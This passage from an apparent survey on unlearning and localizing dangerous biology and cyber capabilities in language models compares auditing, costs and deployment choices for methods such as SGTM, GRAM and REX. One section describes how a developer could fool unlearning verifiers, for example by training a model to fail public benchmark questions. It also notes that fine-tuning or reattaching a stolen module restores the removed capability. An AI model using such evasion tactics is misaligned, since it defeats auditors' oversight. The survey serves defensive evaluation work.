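and compares the result with the next entry. If a developer had falsified 1 percent of the steps, repeating 300 random ones would expose at least one false entry with a probability of about 95 percent. For SGTM, the auditor could also check that the retained parameters never changed on labelled forget text. But replaying requires complete logs and exactly repeatable calculations, which are hard to achieve when thousands of processors work in parallel.

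The auditor also has to check the labels, since a perfectly recorded run can still include dangerous text that the classifier missed. Random sampling is a weak way to find such text. If an auditor reads 3,000 random documents and finds nothing dangerous, the true share could still be as high as 0.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In a corpus the size of *Deep Ignorance*'s, that would be 410,000 documents. Sampling documents that the filter only just accepted would be more efficient.

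The same survey covers a mathematical guarantee, certified forgetting. It compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the deleted data, and requires, for every set S of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(unlearned model in S) / P(retrained model in S) ≤ e^ε

With ε = 0.1, each outcome may be at most about 11 percent more likely, or 10 percent less likely, than after retraining. Proofs of this guarantee often depend on conditions that the loss of a large neural network does not meet. The guarantee also covers only particular records, not everything a model has learned about a subject.

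With localization, a developer can also let the auditor repeat the ablation. The auditor receives the full model and a list of the parameters to delete, deletes them and confirms that the result is identical to the released model. The auditor can then run the random and gradual controls independently. Repeating the ablation proves where the released weights came from, but not that the deleted part held all the knowledge. It also requires the developer to trust the auditor with the dangerous version.

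None of these checks is safe from a dishonest developer. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) points out that a company can fine-tune a model to produce the outputs it predicts a verifier will expect, without unlearning anything. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, sort existing checks into two types and present procedures that get past both while the model keeps the information. These papers concern people who want their own data deleted, but the same weakness applies to dangerous capabilities. The WMDP questions are public, so a developer could train a model to fail them. Auditors should therefore use unpublished questions and not tell the developer in advance which attacks they will use.

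### A checklist applied to REX

Jin and colleagues report that deleting the copied experts lowers Qwen3.5's accuracy on WMDP biology by 48.4 points, from 80.8 to 32.4 percent, and conclude that those experts store the knowledge. Someone deciding whether the public model really lacks dangerous biology could ask the following questions:

| Question | Answer for Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|
| Does the score describe the model the public would get? | Only if the developer releases the base model. The instruction-tuned version scores 42.8 percent. |
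| Could a model guess the answers? | Yes. The researchers used the standard multiple-choice test, without a cloze version. |
| Did neighbouring knowledge survive? | Partly. MMLU fell from 82.4 to 77.2 percent, mostly in biology and health. |
| Did a control deletion leave the capability intact? | Yes, but only in Intern-S2 and before cleanup. |
| Does the deleted part account for the whole drop? | No. Before cleanup, the same experts made a difference of 18.9 points. |
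| Is there an oracle or a filtered model for comparison? | No. |
| Did the capability stay away under attack? | The only test was ordinary fine-tuning, which raised the score to 63.0 percent when the copies were already gone. |
| Does the training history exclude the knowledge? | No. The original model scored 83.2 percent. |
| Can outsiders repeat the experiment? | Largely. The original model has open weights, and researchers can apply for the forget text. |

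These answers support the narrower claim that REX removes some of the dangerous biology from Qwen3.5 and makes much of the rest harder to use. Jin and colleagues could strengthen this claim fairly easily by adding a cloze test, repeating the random deletion on Qwen3.5, and fine-tuning the released weights on biology. An oracle would be harder to provide because it requires training Qwen3.5 again without the dangerous material.

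## Costs and the choice of method

Removing a capability takes training compute and can make a model worse at other things, particularly useful subjects close to the dangerous one. It can also require serving more parameters, labeling more text and doing more engineering work. Each method does well in some of these respects and poorly in others, so the best choice depends on who will use the model and whether it already exists.

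### Compute, parameters and engineering

| Method | Training compute | Parameters served | Labels | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | One full run per version | One full model per version | All the training data | A classifier, then ordinary training |
| SGTM | One run | One model | Reliable labels for part of the data | Gradient masks in every layer |
| GRAM | One run | One model with extra modules | Labels for at least part of the data | A custom training procedure |
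| Adapters on a filtered model | About one run | One model with extra adapters | All the training data | Ordinary training, then a short run per adapter |
| REX | A few hundred million tokens after pretraining | One model with 3 to 6 percent more experts | A sample of each kind of text | New settings for each model and subject |
| Post hoc unlearning | A short run per version | One full model per version | A sample of each kind of text | New settings for each model, subject and version |

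Roland and colleagues compared these costs for five capability profiles of their 800-million-parameter model, one without any of the four dangerous subjects and four with one subject each. Filtering produced five separate models and took five times the baseline's training compute, while GRAM took a single run. With one module on, the GRAM model had 10 percent more active MLP parameters than the baseline. All four modules together add 40 percent, or 197 million parameters, which is about a quarter of the whole model. Serving a customer who needs all four subjects therefore takes roughly a quarter more computation per token.

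The researchers trained GRAM on about 1.4 percent less text than the baseline so that both used the same total compute. The reduction was small because, at their settings, a module takes part in about 23 percent of batches and makes the model 6 percent larger.

In model branching, the developer trains a base model on filtered data, copies it, and fine-tunes each copy on one dangerous subject. In tests, this performed about as well as GRAM for the same compute, but each capability profile still needed its own full-sized model.

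MaxEnt also produces a separate model for each profile. Each one took 2,000 steps of unlearning, plus an automated search for a good learning rate and retain weight. The fifteen restricted profiles would therefore take 30,000 unlearning steps, compared with about 23,600 steps to train the original model. If both kinds of step use the same amount of compute, unlearning all fifteen would take more compute than pretraining.

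Post hoc unlearning takes by far the least compute to produce a single version of a model. Shilov and colleagues applied RMU to their Wikipedia model in 250 steps of four sequences each. Pretraining used 9,689 steps of 512 sequences each, about 5,000 times as many sequences in total.

REX takes only slightly more compute than ordinary unlearning. To remove biology from Qwen3.5, Jin and colleagues used 273 million tokens to train the original experts and the router, plus one pass through the forget set for the cleanup. The nine unlearning methods they compared it with each used about 281 million tokens. The added experts barely change the compute needed to run the model, because the router still picks eight experts per token.

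### Losses in general ability

Shilov and colleagues report that SGTM's losses on general knowledge (articles on culture, geography and history) were equivalent to a compute penalty of 5 to 6 percent.

The filtered models did better on these articles than the unfiltered one, by the equivalent of 10 percent more compute for the weak filter and 15 percent for the strict one. Some of this gain comes from the extra general text they trained on. But the weak filter removed only 3.7 percent of the tokens, so its model could train on only about 4 percent more general text. The 10 percent figure is therefore probably too high, perhaps because converting small differences in loss into compute magnifies any error. SGTM's penalty comes from the same conversion and is similarly uncertain.

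Looser masking can eliminate the penalty, but it makes removal by ablation less effective. In the version of SGTM designed for trusted users, the full model was 1 percent better than the baseline on general knowledge and 3 percent worse on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

GRAM's losses were also small. In the story experiment, its compute ratio on core stories was 0.94, compared with 0.96 for MaxEnt, so unlearning had little advantage. In a later test of 200-million-parameter models with the improved training procedure, GRAM reached 0.99 on general text and LoRA adapters reached 0.94, each in a single run.

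### Losses in neighbouring subjects

REX lowers accuracy most sharply in subjects close to the removed one. The table shows MMLU accuracy before and after removal, without further fine-tuning, and separates neighbouring subjects from the rest. For biology, the neighbouring subjects are the ten on biology and health, which make up 15 percent of the questions. For cybersecurity, they are the four on computer science, which make up 3 percent.

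| Model and removed subject | Neighbouring subjects, original | Neighbouring subjects, public version | Other subjects, original | Other subjects, public version | Share of total loss in neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 86.9% | 66.9% | 81.7% | 79.0% | 57% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 88.7% | 68.2% | 84.4% | 83.2% | 75% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 81.5% | 59.8% | 73.1% | 70.3% | 58% |
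| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 81.8% | 58.5% | 82.5% | 81.4% | 40% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 87.4% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 84.4% | 46% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 69.7% | 47.3% | 74.5% | 72.7% | 27% |

The average score understates this loss because Qwen3.5's 20-point drop on 15 percent of the questions lowers it by only 3 points. A medical student using the public version would notice a much larger decline than the overall drop from 82.4 to 77.2 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the score on biology and health to 72.8 percent, still 14 points below the original.

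Jin and colleagues interpret these losses as a sign that REX removes knowledge, whereas cleanup alone only suppresses answers to the benchmark. That may be partly true, but a developer who wants to remove dangerous virology knowledge has no reason to remove ordinary health knowledge too.

The nine unlearning methods had very different side effects on the same models. RMU left Qwen3.5's MMLU score unchanged at 82.4 percent, but fine-tuning then raised its score on dangerous biology from 44.1 to 78.3 percent. NPO lowered MMLU by 5 points, almost as much as REX did, but lowered the dangerous biology score by only 6.8 points. When the target was cybersecurity, RMU lowered Qwen3.5's school mathematics score by 8.9 points, compared with 2.6 for REX.

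In biology, RMU removed as much as REX only on Gemma 4, where the two methods also did about the same damage. The model scored 60.4 percent on biology and health after RMU and 59.8 percent after REX. Thorough removal may therefore cause some of the damage, whichever method a developer uses.

### The arithmetic of capability profiles

With *n* removable subjects, each on or off, one localized model offers 2ⁿ versions. Filtering needs a separate run for each version that somebody actually wants. If *v* is that number, *C* is the price of a run and *p* is the extra compute that localization needs, then

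filtering costs *v* × *C*

localization costs (1 + *p*) × *C*

Suppose that a run costs $100 million and that localization needs 5 percent more compute to match ordinary training:

| Versions wanted | Filtering | Localization | Saving from localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $105 million | −$5 million |
| 2 | $200 million | $105 million | $95 million |
| 3 | $300 million | $105 million | $195 million |
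| 16 | $1,600 million | $105 million | $1,495 million |

Four removable subjects give sixteen possible versions of a model, but few companies would sell them all. A company might need three: a public model, one for biology laboratories and one for security firms. Localization still saves a lot in that case, but not when the company wants only one version. It then costs slightly more than filtering, and the developer discards the modules it trained. The remaining reason to use localization is that it can remove more than filtering when many labels are missing.

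Training sixteen filtered models is also the most expensive alternative. A developer can get several versions from about one training run by adding adapters to a filtered model, so adapters are the more relevant comparison for a company considering GRAM. GRAM's advantage over adapters is that its modules worked together when all four were on, whereas the adapters interfered with one another. But a developer who knows which combinations customers want could train one adapter for each, which Roland and colleagues did not test.

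GRAM also needs less storage than filtering. Sixteen filtered models with 800 million parameters each have 12.8 billion parameters in total, while the GRAM model with all its modules has about 1 billion. Adding modules increases storage, and twenty modules of the size used in the 800-million-parameter model would more than double its stored parameters. The extra modules don't slow a version that uses only one, and in the story experiment, general performance stayed at about 0.88 as the number of removable topics rose from 4 to 20.

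### Four decisions

The following cases again assume that a full training run costs $100 million.

For a new closed model with vetted biology customers, the developer should filter dangerous biology out of the training data, then train an adapter on it and attach the adapter only for the vetted laboratories. This costs about $100 million, and training a second model for them instead would bring the total to $200 million. GRAM is the second choice. In the 200-million-parameter comparison, its advantage over adapters in general ability was equivalent to 5 percent of a training run, or $5 million here, which is a weak reason to adopt a new pretraining procedure for one subject.

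GRAM would become the better choice if the laboratories needed the model to learn far more biology than an adapter can hold. Its module learns throughout pretraining, and the shared weights learn some of the subject too. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that models learn a subject better from pretraining than from later fine-tuning. Each adapter in the main GRAM experiment learned from about 40 million tokens, or 0.25 percent of the training data. All of biology might come closer to 3.7 percent, its share of Wikipedia, which is about fifteen times as much.

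For a new open-weight release, the developer should filter the training data, because nobody will receive the dangerous version. Running the filter should add less than 1 percent to the compute. Adding DETER's unlearning steps, for about 2 percent more compute, could make the model harder to fine-tune. The second choice is SGTM, with the forget part deleted before release. Going by the Wikipedia experiment, the SGTM model would match a $95 million ordinary model on general knowledge and a $62 million one on neighbouring subjects. A model trained with the weak filter would do at least as well as the full $100 million model on general knowledge and match a $93 million one on neighbouring subjects.

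GRAM would be the better choice if the classifier were poor. With half the labels missing, it removed much more of the dangerous capability than filtering did. Roland and colleagues tested only with all the labels or half of them, so their results do not show how many must be missing before GRAM does better. The developer should have experts label a sample before training to find out how much the classifier misses. If it catches 98 percent of the dangerous documents, as the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* did in testing, filtering is probably good enough.

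REX is the reasonable choice for a company that has a finished mixture-of-experts model, such as Qwen3.5, and wants both a public version without dangerous biology and a full version for vetted users. If the company fine-tunes the full model and then deletes the copied experts, the public version scores 42.8 percent on dangerous biology. With RMU cleanup alone, the model scores 78.8 percent after the same fine-tuning. The full version scores 81.7 percent, only 2.3 points below the original model after the same training.

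The second-best option is to apply RMU to a copy and keep the original for vetted users, which requires serving two 35-billion-parameter models. The company should prefer this if many of its public users rely on the model for biology or health. It could then offer the public version only through an interface and rely on classifiers to catch what RMU fails to remove. REX is also a poor choice if the weights will be public and the remaining knowledge is dangerous, since ordinary fine-tuning can bring the downloaded model back to 63.0 percent.

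The company should test REX on its own model first. For cybersecurity in Gemma 4, deleting the copies before fine-tuning left the score only 1.9 points lower than cleanup alone.

A developer that finds a danger only after training a dense model has no separate experts to copy or delete. If the model is available only through an interface, the developer should apply a post hoc method such as CIR with MCU, which needs little compute and lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU score by less than a point. The developer should also keep its classifiers and stop customers from fine-tuning the model until it has tested the result. The second choice is UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and retrains it by distillation. Even if UNDO needs only the 60 to 80 percent of retraining compute that its developers report, it would cost $60 million to $80 million, which is hard to justify while the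 weights are private.

If the developer planned to publish the weights, the choice would be reversed, because outsiders could then fine-tune the model as much as they liked. UNDO would be worth considering, but it has matched filtering only in small models. If the developer can label the training data well, retraining on filtered data is safer and may cost little more.

### Complexity and unproven performance

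Even a developer who wants several versions might reasonably decide against localization. Roland and colleagues concede that GRAM would take significant effort to put into production and add complexity that leading developers may want to avoid. In their experiments, they had to freeze each module on every batch from which it should not learn, and keep a separate optimizer for each set of parameters, to stop gradients from general text mixing with a module's much rarer training signal. This fix caused the anomaly in their largest model because they had not adjusted a related setting, and a similar mistake in a $100 million run would be very expensive.

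People have long worried that modular networks may perform worse than ordinary ones, in which every parameter can learn from all the data. Earlier modular designs never became popular. GRAM's results so far suggest that the loss in performance can be small, because most of the network is still shared. Existing safeguards also take work, since developers have to retune refusal training and classifiers for every release, as Roland and colleagues point out in their post on GRAM. Adapters avoid most of the complexity, so a company has good reason to try them first.

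The lack of evidence at full scale is a stronger objection. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, says that the method has not been used in a production model and that it is "not sure it ever will be". The largest GRAM model has 5 billion parameters and was trained on 99 billion tokens. At the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly an eighth of the total for each model in *Deep Ignorance*. The trend up to that size is encouraging, but a company would want to repeat the test on a mid-sized model with its own data before using the method in its flagship model.

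Such a test should include post-training, since nobody has shown that GRAM's separation survives it. REX offers some indirect reassurance. After 250 million tokens of fine-tuning, deleting the copied experts still lowered scores on the dangerous subject by 11.1 to 38.9 points. But that training was brief and did not include reinforcement learning, which Moonshot AI says was one of the stages that made Kimi K3.1 Pro better at hacking.

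### Naming the dangers in advance

Developers also have to choose the removable subjects before training, and they may choose the wrong ones. They could reserve modules for every subject that might become a problem. The results with up to 20 story topics suggest this is feasible, and a module the developer never switches off requires little beyond storage and labelling. This helps with foreseeable subjects such as chemistry, but not with dangers nobody has thought of.

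A developer can still apply post hoc unlearning to a localized model, but the result will be as easy to reverse as unlearning usually is.

### Theft and misuse of the removable part

A company that keeps a dangerous module for trusted users risks having it stolen. With GRAM or REX, anyone who steals the full version of the model also gets the dangerous capability. Filtering alone avoids this risk because no copy of the model has the capability.

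The same is true of an ordinary model, or of the original that a company keeps after unlearning. Localization at least lets the company store the dangerous part separately and give fewer employees and servers access to it. But that part is easier to copy because it is much smaller than the model. At two bytes per parameter, one module of the 800-million-parameter GRAM model takes up about 98 megabytes, compared with 1.6 gigabytes for the rest.

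A stolen module is of little use without the matching model, so the risk from theft depends on whether the rest of the model is public. If a company publishes the ablated weights and sells the full version to vetted customers, a thief needs only the module to rebuild the full version. This could work well, since reattaching the copied experts in REX restored almost all of Qwen3.5's dangerous biology score without any training. The company therefore has to guard the module as carefully as it would guard the full model, and adapters carry the same risk.

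A software error, a dishonest employee or an intruder who controls the server could also switch the module on, even if nobody steals it. A GRAM user cannot do this with a prompt, because the provider sets the switches outside the model. The safest arrangement is to delete the module from every server that handles public requests and run the full version on separate machines for vetted customers. The provider then loses part of the saving from serving everyone with one model but keeps the saving in training.

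Vetted customers can also misuse the capability or lose control of their accounts. No removal method protects against this, so the company still has to monitor how customers use the full version. It can limit the damage by giving each customer only the modules they need, so that a stolen account at a virology laboratory does not also provide help with hacking. If no customer needs a module, the company should delete every copy of it.
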